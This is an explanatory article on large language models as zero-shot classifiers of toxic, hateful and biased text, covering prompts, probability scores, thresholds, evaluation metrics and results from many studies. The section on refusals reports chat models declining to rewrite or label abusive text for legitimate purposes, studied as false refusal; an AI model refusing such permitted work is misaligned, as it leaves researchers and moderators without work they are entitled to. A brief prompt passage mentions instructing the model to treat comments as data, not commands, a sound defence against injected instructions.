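# Large language models as zero-shot classifiers of biased and toxic text: accuracy, consistency and cost

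## What does it mean to use a language model as a zero-shot classifier?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because the models follow instructions in ordinary language, anyone can also use them as classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories. The user supplies a comment, asks whether it is toxic, and takes the reply as a label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification when the prompt contains no labelled examples and nobody has trained the model for the task. It is appealing because older classifiers need thousands of texts that people have labelled by hand. How far to trust the labels depends on how closely they match human judgement and whether they change with the wording of the prompt or the version of the model. A smaller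 trained model may also do the job better or more cheaply.

Online platforms want such labels for moderation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes models that apply a platform's written policy to posts, label training data for smaller classifiers and summarise evidence for the people who review appeals. Large platforms tend to reserve the big models for doubtful cases, since running one on every post is slow and expensive. Social scientists use the labels for measurement. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used models to label 1.25 million comments from news sites to see whether conversations grow more toxic as reply threads get deeper. AI developers use the labels to measure how many of their own models' outputs are toxic.

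### Perspective API and its closure

For most of the past decade, a single free service, Perspective API, did much of this work. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017. Given a short text, it returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 tested the API itself, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate the models. For example, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (January 2026) uses Perspective to score the outputs of open models such as Gemma, Llama and Mistral.

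Perspective is not a zero-shot classifier, because Jigsaw trained it on comments that people had labelled. Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving it version numbers, so users could not tell when it had done so. Users cannot change the definition of toxicity behind the score, only choose the score above which a text counts as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often picked this cut-off ad hoc (0.7, for example) and did not report it.

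Jigsaw will shut down its Perspective API on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw writes that AI capabilities have evolved and that demand for a standalone tool has fallen. It stopped accepting usage requests after February 2026 and offers no help with migration. Many users will probably switch to language models, as staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, already recommend to users of its Perspective plugin. After the switch, the person who writes the prompt is responsible for deciding what "toxic" means.

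### One comment, from instruction to label

The prompts published by Yue and Vance show how their program would ask a model to classify a comment that a reader might leave under a news article, such as "Did you even read the article, or only the headline?" The program first sends the model a general instruction to act as a careful moderator of comments on news sites. It then asks the model to rate the toxicity of the comment below as (A) very toxic, (B) toxic, (C) hard to say or (D) not toxic, with short definitions of the two toxic options. The comment follows in quotation marks, cut at 2,000 characters if it is longer. In the last line, the program asks for a single letter.

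A script searches the model's reply for an option letter, and a rule fixed in advance turns A and B into "toxic" and C and D into "not toxic", so a reply of "B" labels the comment toxic. A platform might prefer to send comments marked C, "hard to say", to a human moderator. The script also needs a rule for replies with no letter. Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the models in the study, occasionally started an explanation and hit the length limit before giving a letter. Its replies had no usable letter for about 0.08% of comments, and for 0.3% when the prompt also showed the comment being replied to.

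A zero-shot prompt can define the category, but it doesn't have to. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested hate-speech prompts with and without a definition. The shorter prompt names the task and the two permitted answers, "hate" and "non-hate". The longer one opens with a definition of hate speech and explains what each answer means. Both tell the model to treat the text as data, not instructions, in case a comment contains commands. The commercial language models in the study had to return their answers as JSON, a structured format that a script can read easily.

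### Written answers, probabilities and thresholds

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. An analyst can therefore use the written answer, as above, or look at the probabilities of the option letters at the position where the answer should begin. The probabilities provide a score as well as a label, but they are available only if the analyst runs the model or the vendor discloses them.

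For a yes/no question, Wang and Chang (2022), in *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, give the formula, which they take from earlier work by Schick and colleagues:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The division removes the probability given to other words. Wang and Chang also tried a method that needs no answer from the model. It compares the comment's probability after a request to write something toxic with its probability after a request to write something non-toxic, and assigns the label from the request that makes the comment more probable.

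The answer score is calculated in much the same way with four options. Suppose that, for the comment about the headline, the model assigns 0.04 to A, 0.32 to B, 0.14 to C and 0.40 to D, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over other tokens. The two toxic options, A and B, sum to 0.36 and all four letters sum to 0.90, so the score is 0.36/0.90 = 0.40. The most likely written answer is D (not toxic), but the score would still lead to a flag if the threshold were 0.3 rather than 0.5.

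The seemingly neutral threshold of 0.5 can flag far more text than human raters would. Yue and Vance tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on news comments, 7.6% of which human raters had called toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, Qwen flagged 57% of the comments, including 92% of the toxic ones and 54% of the others. When Yue and Vance raised the threshold until Qwen flagged about as many comments as the raters had, it wrongly flagged only 6% of the non-toxic comments but caught just 28% of the toxic ones. The right threshold depends on which error is worse. Matching the human rate also requires at least a sample of human labels, so a threshold set that way is no longer purely zero-shot.

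The written answer and the probabilities can also disagree. A chat model may open with a polite preamble or a refusal, so the probabilities at the first position reveal little about the option it names a few words later. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports a mismatch in 51.4% of cases for Llama2-7b-Chat on a multiple-choice exam, with accuracy of 41.0% by the written answer and 34.9% by the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) adds that written answers were more robust when the researchers perturbed the questions, and it warns against relying on first-token probabilities alone. Both papers concern older models and general exam questions, so the gap may differ in size for toxicity labels today. It still takes little effort to check a few hundred replies both ways.

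Since 2026 several companies have sold structured decision models, which take a text and a question in plain language and return one of a fixed set of answers with a score, instead of a written answer. TypeSafe's Jev accepts yes/no questions, choices among up to 255 named options, and ratings on a scale of two to ten levels, according to *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026). OpenAI offers much the same three kinds of question, according to its *Decisions* guide. Users still have to choose a threshold for the score, which Šuppa and Kopčan set at 0.5 for most yes/no questions before they looked at any results.

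### Toxic, offensive, hateful and biased text

Everyday speech uses these words loosely, but a classifier's score depends on which of them the human labellers had in mind.

Most datasets follow Jigsaw in defining *toxicity* as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion, such as "Nobody asked you, so go and bore someone else." *Offensive language* is the vaguest of the terms and usually covers coarse or insulting wording, whether or not it attacks anyone. "What a load of crap that film was" is offensive to some readers but unlikely to make anyone leave a discussion. *Hate speech* is abuse aimed at people because of a group they belong to, as in "Immigrants are lazy and should stay out." *Biased text* slants, stereotypes or demeans, often in polite words, as in "She is surprisingly good at maths for a girl." Bias in this sense is a property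 of the text, but a classifier can also be biased if its errors fall more heavily on some speakers or subjects than on others.

The definitions are open to question. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that its instructions let raters label a comment toxic if it met either condition. They also cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that toxicity makes people leave.

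The definition of hate speech varies by dataset. Paschalides and colleagues give the definitions used by four datasets. In Dynamic, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, only vulnerable, marginalised or discriminated-against groups can be targets, and the definition explicitly excludes men, white people and heterosexuals. HateCheck, a set of constructed test sentences, covers abuse based on sex in general. "Men are all useless" would therefore count as hate speech under HateCheck's definition but not under Dynamic's, so a model that gives the sentence the same label for both datasets must be wrong on one of them.

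The border between offensive and hateful text causes a similar problem. HateXplain, a dataset of posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, labels each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. When researchers need a yes/no label, they usually count the offensive posts as "non-hate". Anyone who then asks a model whether these posts are *toxic* and scores its answers against the hate labels will count every offensive post it flags as an error. The 1,924 test posts used by Paschalides and colleagues include 548 offensive ones.

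### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned

In few-shot prompting, the user adds a few labelled examples to the prompt without changing the model. Yue and Vance did this in one experiment with 8 and with 16 comments, each formatted like the real question and followed by the correct letter. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on labelled texts until its outputs fit them. Fine-tuned classifiers are usually small. Paschalides and colleagues, for example, trained DistilBERT, a compact language model that predates chat assistants, on between 15,000 and 28,000 labelled texts, depending on the dataset. A policy-conditioned model is also trained for moderation, but it learns to apply whatever written rules the user supplies rather than one fixed definition.

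Labelled examples carry information that an instruction may lack. Šuppa and Kopčan ran Jev on 46 test sets from published papers, and on 34 of them it scored below the paper's own method. For 18 of the 34, they attributed the lower score mainly to a labelling convention that the label's name does not reveal. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the author's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 test posts, while the annotators had given it to 150. A classifier trained on the annotators' labels can learn such a convention, but a zero-shot model gets no information about it unless someone writes it into the prompt.

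"Zero-shot" describes how people use a model, not what was in its training data. That data may well have included public datasets, and Paschalides and colleagues say they cannot rule this out for the datasets they used.

### Gold labels and measures

To score a classifier, researchers compare its labels with human ones, which they call gold labels. In Civil Comments, the collection of news comments that Yue and Vance used, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. Two thirds of the comments had exactly four raters, who saw each comment without the one it answered. A model can apply the definition in its prompt correctly and still contradict the gold label if the annotators understood the category differently.

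In a made-up example that illustrates the usual measures, 80 of 1,000 comments are toxic by the gold label. A model flags 200 comments, of which 70 are toxic. It therefore misses 10 toxic comments, raises 130 false alarms, and correctly leaves 790 comments unflagged. The last column of the table gives the scores of a classifier that never flags anything.

| Measure | Calculation for the model | Model | Never flags |
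|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all labels that are right | (70 + 790) / 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Precision: share of flagged comments that are toxic | 70 / 200 | 0.35 | undefined |
| Recall: share of toxic comments flagged | 70 / 80 | 0.875 | 0 |
| False-positive rate: share of non-toxic comments flagged | 130 / 920 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | (0.50 + 0.92) / 2 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.86 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752) | 0.44 | 0 |

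The useless classifier scores best on accuracy because toxic comments are rare, and Wang and Chang dropped accuracy for this reason. Macro-F1 corrects for the imbalance. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.50 for the toxic class here and 0.92 for the non-toxic class. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, so the 80 toxic comments count as much as the 920 others. A macro-F1 near 0.5 is a poor score. Paschalides and colleagues calculate that a classifier could get 0.431 on one of their datasets, where about a quarter of the comments are hateful, by labelling everything non-hate.

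Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. The model flags 20% of comments as toxic and the gold label marks 8%. If the two were unrelated, they would agree on "toxic" in 0.20 × 0.08 = 1.6% of cases and on "not toxic" in 0.80 × 0.92 = 73.6%, or 75.2% in total. The model agrees with the gold label in 86% of cases, which is 10.8 percentage points above chance. Kappa divides this by the largest possible improvement over chance, 24.8 points, to give about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

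A kappa of 0.44 is close to that of a single human rater. Yue and Vance took one rater at random for each news comment and compared that rater's label with the majority label of the others, which gave a kappa of 0.43. The single rater missed about 40% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the non-toxic ones, whereas the constructed model misses one toxic comment in eight and wrongly flags 14% of the non-toxic ones.

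## How often do the labels agree with human labels of toxicity and hate speech?

Language models agree with human labellers more often than they did in the first tests, in 2023, but agreement depends heavily on the texts. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, has a macro-F1 of 0.98 on sentences constructed to test hate-speech classifiers and 0.68 on comments from social media. Hate speech is much rarer in ordinary traffic than in either test set, so most of the posts a model flags there may not be hateful.

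### The first tests

*Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) tested language models available in 2023 on 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and the message board 4chan. Half of the comments were toxic by the median rating of five people. Each model received Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and rated the comments from 1 to 10. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, agreed with the raters on 73% of comments. Guessing would get 50%, and Perspective API got 66% at its best threshold. The larger GPT-4 also reached 73%, and the older GPT-3 was two points lower.

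Two people then read 200 of GPT-4's errors. About a third of the false alarms came from slurs, profanity or stereotypes in comments that the original raters had not found toxic. Many of the toxic comments that GPT-4 missed were sarcastic or contained no direct attack. The two readers agreed with GPT-4 on 28% of the false alarms, so some of the measured error comes from the original raters' labels.

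Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 in separate questions whether each of 3,481 comments, mostly on political news, was hateful, offensive or toxic. They reported that its answers matched the majority vote of five crowdworkers about 80% of the time. With a prompt that demanded a one-word answer, accuracy was 87% for "hateful", 82% for "offensive" and 75% for "toxic". However, the crowdworkers had called only 12% of the comments hateful and 23% toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 88% and 77% on those two questions. GPT-3.5 found 34% of the hateful comments. It found 86% of the toxic ones, but the crowdworkers agreed with only 47% of its "toxic" labels.

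### Two commercial models on four datasets

In October 2026, Paschalides and colleagues published HateDecide, a much broader comparison. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, every test text in four English datasets: Dynamic, HateXplain, HateCheck and Measuring Hate Speech (MHS). MHS consists of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, with about three human judgements for each. The prompt included the dataset's definition of hate speech. The researchers turned off reasoning, the steps a model can write out before it answers, so the scores may understate what the two models can do.

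| Dataset | Kind of text | Test texts | Share hateful | Macro-F1, GPT-6 Sol | Macro-F1, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Constructed test sentences | 3,728 | 69% | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| Dynamic | Texts written to fool classifiers | 4,120 | 55% | 0.897 | 0.858 |
| HateXplain | Posts from Twitter and Gab | 1,924 | 31% | 0.776 | 0.677 |
| MHS | Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | 3,203 | 24% | 0.682 | 0.691 |

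Every model in HateDecide labelled the same texts, so the researchers could compare any two models text by text. To see whether a gap between two models might come from the choice of texts, they redrew each test set at random 10,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. They kept near-copies together when redrawing, because HateCheck contains many sentences from the same template and some texts in Dynamic differ by only a word or two. They counted a gap as real only if the range of recalculated values, widened to allow for the number of comparisons, excluded zero. By this standard, the commercial models beat all of the structured decision models only on Dynamic.

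*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports fairly close agreement on toxicity. Three of the researchers labelled 766 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI, using Jigsaw's definition and a written codebook, under which criticism of an AI company, for example, is toxic only if it is rude or insulting. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with their labels at a kappa of 0.72, the highest among eight detectors. By comparison, Sol's precision and recall on HateXplain imply a kappa of about 0.55, and the single human rater in Yue and Vance's news comments agreed with the others at 0.43.

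Zhang and colleagues had years of experience with online toxicity and discussed the posts after labelling them separately, which probably made their labels more consistent than those on the news comments. A classifier can agree more closely with consistent labels than with erratic ones even if its judgement is no better, so these results are not enough to conclude that GPT-5.4-mini judges toxicity better than people do.

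### Why the scores differ between datasets

Each sentence in HateCheck tests one ability, such as recognising a threat or a reply that condemns hate. Each was written with a label in mind, and few are borderline. Dynamic is meant to be hard, but its examples were written to fool classifiers from around 2021, and a newer model may not have the same weaknesses.

Real posts are less clear-cut, and the gold label in MHS and HateXplain is the majority view of a few people, who may have had to guess what a post referred to. The model may also be using a different definition from theirs. HateXplain's annotation instructions are unpublished, so Paschalides and colleagues prompted the model with the definition from an older dataset that has the same three classes.

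On MHS, one small structured decision model reached a macro-F1 of 0.801, 11 points above Luna and 12 above Sol. The labels must therefore follow some pattern that the two commercial models miss, so noisy labels cannot fully explain their lower scores.

Sol might also have scored higher on some test sets because it saw them in training, since they all date from 2021 or 2022. It does worse on HateXplain and MHS than on the other two datasets, which suggests that it did not simply memorise the labels. This evidence is weaker for HateCheck, because its repetitive sentences would be easy to memorise.

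New texts allow a more direct check of whether a model scores better on texts it may have seen before. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had GPT-5-mini label about 7,800 texts from HateBench, a published collection of language-model texts about identity groups. They then generated a new collection in much the same way and labelled 900 of the new texts themselves. GPT-5-mini's F1 for hate was 0.865 on the published texts and 0.846 on the new ones. Familiarity therefore seems to have made little difference here, although the two collections are not perfectly matched. HateDecide has no such check for Sol or Luna.

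### The border between offensive and hateful

The models do worst at separating hate speech from merely offensive language. Paschalides and colleagues also gave 1,000 HateXplain posts to Sol with all three of the dataset's labels as options, and its macro-F1 fell to 0.604. Its F1 was 0.694 for hateful posts, 0.671 for normal ones and 0.448 for offensive ones. Sol labelled fewer than half of the offensive posts correctly, marking 42% of them as hate and 14% as normal.

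Offensive and hateful posts often contain the same swear words and insults, and a short post may not make clear who the target is. "You lot are all the same, absolute scum" is hate speech if "you lot" means an ethnic group, but only offensive if it means the supporters of a rival football club. Training on the dataset's own labels barely helps. The better of two trained classifiers reached an F1 of 0.473 on the offensive posts.

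With only two labels to choose from, Luna flagged doubtful posts as hateful more readily than Sol did. Luna found 94% of the hateful posts in HateXplain, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Sol found 78%, and 64% of the posts it flagged were hateful. A platform that wants a human to review every possible case of hate speech might prefer Luna, despite its lower macro-F1. A platform that removes posts automatically would do better with Sol, though more than a third of its removals would still be mistakes.

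GPT-5-mini also wrongly flagged more texts than it missed when Becker and colleagues tested it on the published HateBench texts. It labelled 748 non-hateful texts as hate and 270 hateful texts as non-hate.

### Hostility in polite words

Some hostile posts contain no abusive language. A writer may say that a town must keep its streets safe and that everyone knows what has happened since the newcomers arrived, leaving readers to conclude that the newcomers should go. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz call this "soft hate" in *SoftHateBench* (2026). They took 4,745 hateful posts from existing datasets and used language models to produce three politer versions of each. The first makes a reasonable-sounding argument against the group. The second refers to the group only indirectly, and the third also hides the hostility behind hints and disclaimers.

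The table gives the percentage of texts that three of the models labelled as hate. The last row comes from a check of 500 cases, in which human annotators decided whether they could infer a hostile position from the text.

| | Original posts | Polite argument | Group named indirectly | Hostility only hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
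| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| Human annotators | not checked | 85.0 | 76.0 | 64.0 |

All three models miss much more when the hostility is implicit. GPT-5-mini's detection rate, for example, falls from 91.6% on the original posts to 49.8% on the vaguest texts. Part of the drop in all three models comes from the texts themselves, since the annotators found no hostile position in 36% of the vaguest ones.

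The test also contains no harmless texts, so a model that labelled everything as hate would score 100%. The high figures for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, may partly reflect a tendency to label texts as hate. It is debatable whether a moderation model should catch these texts. Su and colleagues designed them to comply with platform rules, and a model that flagged every such argument would probably also flag ordinary political disagreement about immigration or religion. The misses matter more to a researcher measuring hostility towards a group, because a count based on these labels would leave out hostility that is politely worded.

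### Refusals and unusable replies

Developers train chat models to avoid producing harmful text, so a model may refuse to handle abusive text even for a good purpose. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (January 2026) examines such refusals when users ask for hateful text to be rewritten without the hate. It defines a refusal as false if the instruction was harmless, no matter how toxic the accompanying text was.

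Labelling is a less demanding task than rewriting, and refusals do not seem to be a serious obstacle for recent commercial models. Paschalides and colleagues obtained a valid label from Sol and Luna for all 12,975 texts. The required JSON format did not allow a refusal in words, so any tendency to refuse could only have affected which label a model gave.

Earlier models were much less dependable at giving usable answers. Kumar and colleagues' script could read data from only 32% of the replies from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the crowdworkers' question without requiring a short answer, it gave no clear yes or no on offensiveness for 850 of the 3,481 comments. After they told it to reply only with yes or no, it gave usable answers for all but three.

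Even a few unusable replies can distort a count if they cluster in one class. In their new collection, Becker and colleagues found 124 texts for which GPT-5-mini's reply matched none of the permitted labels. One of the researchers labelled these by hand and found 70 (56%) hateful, compared with 31% of the whole collection. If the researchers had dropped these texts or counted them as "non-hate", they would have slightly undercounted the hate speech.

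### Why most flags can be wrong when hate is rare

A model's precision on a test set is a poor guide to its precision on a platform, because precision depends on how common hate speech is in the text it classifies. Luna's results on HateXplain show how large the difference can be.

Luna's false-positive rate on HateXplain's test set was about 44%. The set has 594 hateful posts, and Luna caught 94% of them, or about 558. If these made up 49% of its flags, it flagged about 1,140 posts in all, including about 580 of the 1,330 non-hateful ones.

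Suppose now that only 1% of posts are hateful and that Luna's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. Of 10,000 posts, 100 are hateful, and Luna flags 94 of them. It also flags 44% of the other 9,900 posts, or about 4,360. Only 94 of its roughly 4,450 flags are right, which is a precision of 2%. In general,

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of posts that are hateful, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate. For Sol, whose false-positive rate on HateXplain was about 20%, the same calculation gives a precision of 4%. Luna would need a false-positive rate just below 1% for half of its flags to be right.

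These figures are too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because an unusually large share of HateXplain's non-hateful test posts (41%) are offensive, and models easily mistake offensive posts for hate. Sol's figure can be roughly corrected. It wrongly flagged about 260 HateXplain posts as hateful. If it flagged 42% of the 548 offensive posts, as it did when it had three labels to choose from, these account for about 230 of the false alarms. The other 30 or so are about 4% of the normal posts. At these rates, in traffic with 1% hateful and 5% offensive posts, about 12% of Sol's flags would be right. That is three times the earlier share, but it still means about seven false alarms for every correct flag.

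### Tests on ordinary traffic

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how common hate speech was on Twitter on 21 September 2022. They drew 240,000 tweets at random from eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common, depending on the language or country.

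They then compared detectors on these tweets and on existing test sets, using average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Across the detectors, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets of real posts and 9.4% on the random tweets. The zero-shot models in this test were small ones from 2024. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 88.5% on HateCheck in English and 4.6% on the English tweets. A detector that ranked tweets at random would score about the share that are hateful, which was 0.4% for the English tweets, so the model did far better than chance but was still of little use for automatic moderation.

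A stronger model did not remove the problem. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 without examples on a larger sample of 540,000 tweets from the same day. Under Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across the eight languages. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. When hate speech is this rare, even a small false-positive rate greatly lowers precision. A model that caught 90% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms for every 26 correct flags.

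Offensive tweets were again the main source of false alarms. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the best trained detectors scored as most hateful, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful. The scores were still useful for deciding what to review first, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%. An analyst with access to a language model's probabilities could rank posts similarly, but Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 only for a label, so they did not test how well it would rank them.

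Kumar and colleagues similarly compared GPT-3.5 with Reddit moderators, who enforce community rules that cover more than hate speech. They gave the model the rules of individual communities and asked which comments it would remove. On test sets in which moderators had removed half of the comments, its precision was 83% and its recall was 43%. On live comments from late 2023, of which moderators removed about 2%, precision fell to 6.2% and recall to 29%.

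The live figure probably understates GPT-3.5's performance, because Reddit's moderators do not see everything. In an earlier study of another tool, moderators said they would have removed 95% of the comments that the tool had flagged but they had left up. Missed posts cannot explain the low precision on Twitter, where three annotators read every tweet in the sample.

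## How well do the models recognise biased text?

Language models usually catch loaded words and open insults. They often miss bias that depends on what a writer leaves out or takes for granted, and they flag harmless text that touches on a sensitive subject. In recent tests without labelled examples, models scored a macro-F1 of about 0.80 on news sentences and 0.73 on posts that may be sexist. The gold labels are also disputable, because people often disagree about what counts as biased.

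### Why bias is hard to label

Biased text can be polite. In "She managed to lead the negotiation successfully", only the words "managed to" imply that her success was a surprise. An article can also be accurate in every sentence and still mislead readers by omitting the other side's reply. A classifier given only the article may be unable to detect that omission.

People also differ in how readily they call text biased. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) asked native speakers of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic to label 6,731 YouTube comments for sexism, with three people for each dialect. The three disagreed on 34% of the comments. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since every annotator got at least 95% of a set of clear cases right.

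Annotators' politics had little effect on their ratings of bias in an experiment by Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), reported in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*. They asked 354 Americans how far they agreed, from 1 to 6, that a news article was biased. Political orientation and attitudes to gender shifted the ratings by less than a tenth of a point. The definition of bias that people had read made a larger difference.

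### One sentence under two definitions

Each participant rated articles for four kinds of bias and saw one of three definitions for each kind. One definition of "linguistic bias" covers words that nudge the reader towards liking or disliking someone, while another covers grammar that shifts or hides responsibility.

One of the example sentences in the study is "Disability benefits were cut by 8%." Under the first definition it is not biased, because "cut" is an ordinary word for a reduction and the sentence neither praises nor blames anyone. Under the second definition it is biased, because the passive voice hides who made the decision. "The minister cut disability benefits by 8%" would be acceptable, and the original might be too if the previous sentence in the article had named the minister. Whether a model is right to answer "not biased" therefore depends on the definition used.

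Ratings of whole articles also depended on the definition. The average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 under the definition about word choice, 3.40 under the one about grammar, and 2.97 under a third about demeaning labels. Longer definitions with more examples made little difference as long as they described the same thing.

The choice of definition affected language models' ratings more than people's. GPT-4o's average ratings for linguistic bias differed by up to 1.5 points between definitions, compared with about 0.8 for people. For gender bias, the gaps were about 1.0 for GPT-4o and 0.3 for people. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people rely on an everyday idea of bias whatever definition they have just read, while models apply the definition more literally. This is useful to an analyst measuring one specific kind of bias, but if the prompt doesn't define bias, the model has to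 supply its own definition.

### Slanted wording in news

The standard test for news is BABE (Bias Annotations By Experts). Its current release has 4,121 sentences on 23 topics, and experts labelled 56% of the sentences biased. The model must classify each sentence as biased or neutral.

*MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 1,000 test sentences. Its macro-F1 was 0.805, with a precision of 93.5% and a recall of 69.9%. It found about 390 of the 559 biased sentences and wrongly flagged fewer than 30 of the 441 neutral ones. On this dataset, its flags were usually right, but counting them would underestimate how much of the news is biased. Joshi and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

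They also built a pipeline in which copies of another open model, Llama 3.3, separately examine a sentence's wording, evidence and framing, then debate the doubtful cases. A claim of bias counts only if it includes a quotation from the text. This pipeline found 82% of the biased sentences and had a macro-F1 of 0.834, close to the 0.841 of MAGPIE, a model trained for the task.

Joshi and colleagues read 100 of the biased texts that the pipeline had missed. In 46 the bias was an omission, in 32 it was the choice of sources, and in 22 it was subtle framing, such as presenting a disputed claim as settled. Most false alarms were factual reports about partisan events, or neutral reports of crimes and disasters that contained emotive words.

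Whole articles are harder for the models to assess. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested six leading models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 news articles. The models were given one-line definitions of nine ways a text can bias its reader, such as stereotyping or using an expert's status in place of evidence. They had to list the ones present in each article and copy out the passages that contained them.

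Without examples in the prompt, the models' F1 for the lists ranged from 0.45 to 0.62, pooled over all nine categories. Two trained annotators scored 0.745 against each other. The models did much worse at finding the passages, with F1 between 0.06 and 0.15, compared with 0.50 for the annotators. The annotators had a detailed codebook, so part of the gap may come from the models' shorter instructions. Adding ten annotated articles to the prompt helped, but the best model reached only 0.22 on the passages.

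The errors suggest that the models rely on surface cues. Even with ten examples, they found "negativity bias", in which a text gives bad news undue weight, in 39 articles on average, while the gold standard had it in 23. In one article that the annotators considered free of bias, all six models marked as biased a plain report of a death toll and a sentence that cited a public health agency for a fact.

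*Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024) reports that models' own political leanings affect whether they label articles as left, centre or right. The paper tested older models, so an analyst comparing left-wing and right-wing outlets should check the current model's errors on each side.

### Sexism and misogyny

In an early test, *Can LLMs assist humans in assessing online misogyny?*, Morbidoni and Sarra (2023) gave GPT-3.5 1,303 Reddit posts, of which experts had labelled 129 misogynistic. They asked "Is the following post misogynistic?" and also tried other wordings. The best combination of prompts was right on 91% of posts, but a classifier that always answered "no" would have scored 90%. With that combination, GPT-3.5's F1 on the misogynistic posts was 0.54, and fewer than half of its flags were correct. A trained BERT model scored 0.43, and individual annotators averaged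 0.71 against the group's agreed labels.

Later models have been tested on EDOS, a dataset from a 2023 competition on detecting sexism. Its 4,000 test texts include 970 sexist ones. In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) asked GPT-5.2 to "Classify the following text as sexist or not sexist", without defining sexism. They then asked it to sort the sexist texts into four categories and into eleven narrower ones. The table compares its macro-F1 with that of a trained system from the competition.

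| Task | GPT-5.2, zero-shot | Trained system |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 0.731 | 0.874 |
| Four categories | 0.454 | 0.720 |
| Eleven categories | 0.338 | 0.549 |

GPT-5.2 does far better than a classifier that always answers "not sexist", which would score 0.43 on the first task, but much worse than the trained system. The gap is widest on the four categories, probably in part because the prompt gave only the category names. It isn't clear from the names that a casual gendered insult belongs under "animosity" and an aggressive attack under "derogation".

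Even the yes/no question can depend on an unexpected rule. In EXIST, a dataset of English and Spanish tweets, a tweet counts as sexist if it describes or criticises sexism. A woman's tweet complaining that her boss thinks women are too emotional to manage a team therefore counts as sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga's guidelines, by contrast, exclude criticism of discrimination and women's accounts of mistreatment.

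GPT-5.2 had a macro-F1 of 0.735 on EXIST with the same short prompt, which did not mention the rule. When Alajmi and Pergola added the rule to longer prompts for Llama 3.3, its agreement with the annotators rose in all six versions they tried. Some of the errors on EXIST therefore occur because the prompt didn't give the model the annotators' definition of sexism. In those cases, a platform that wants to protect women who report sexism would prefer the model's answer to the annotators' label.

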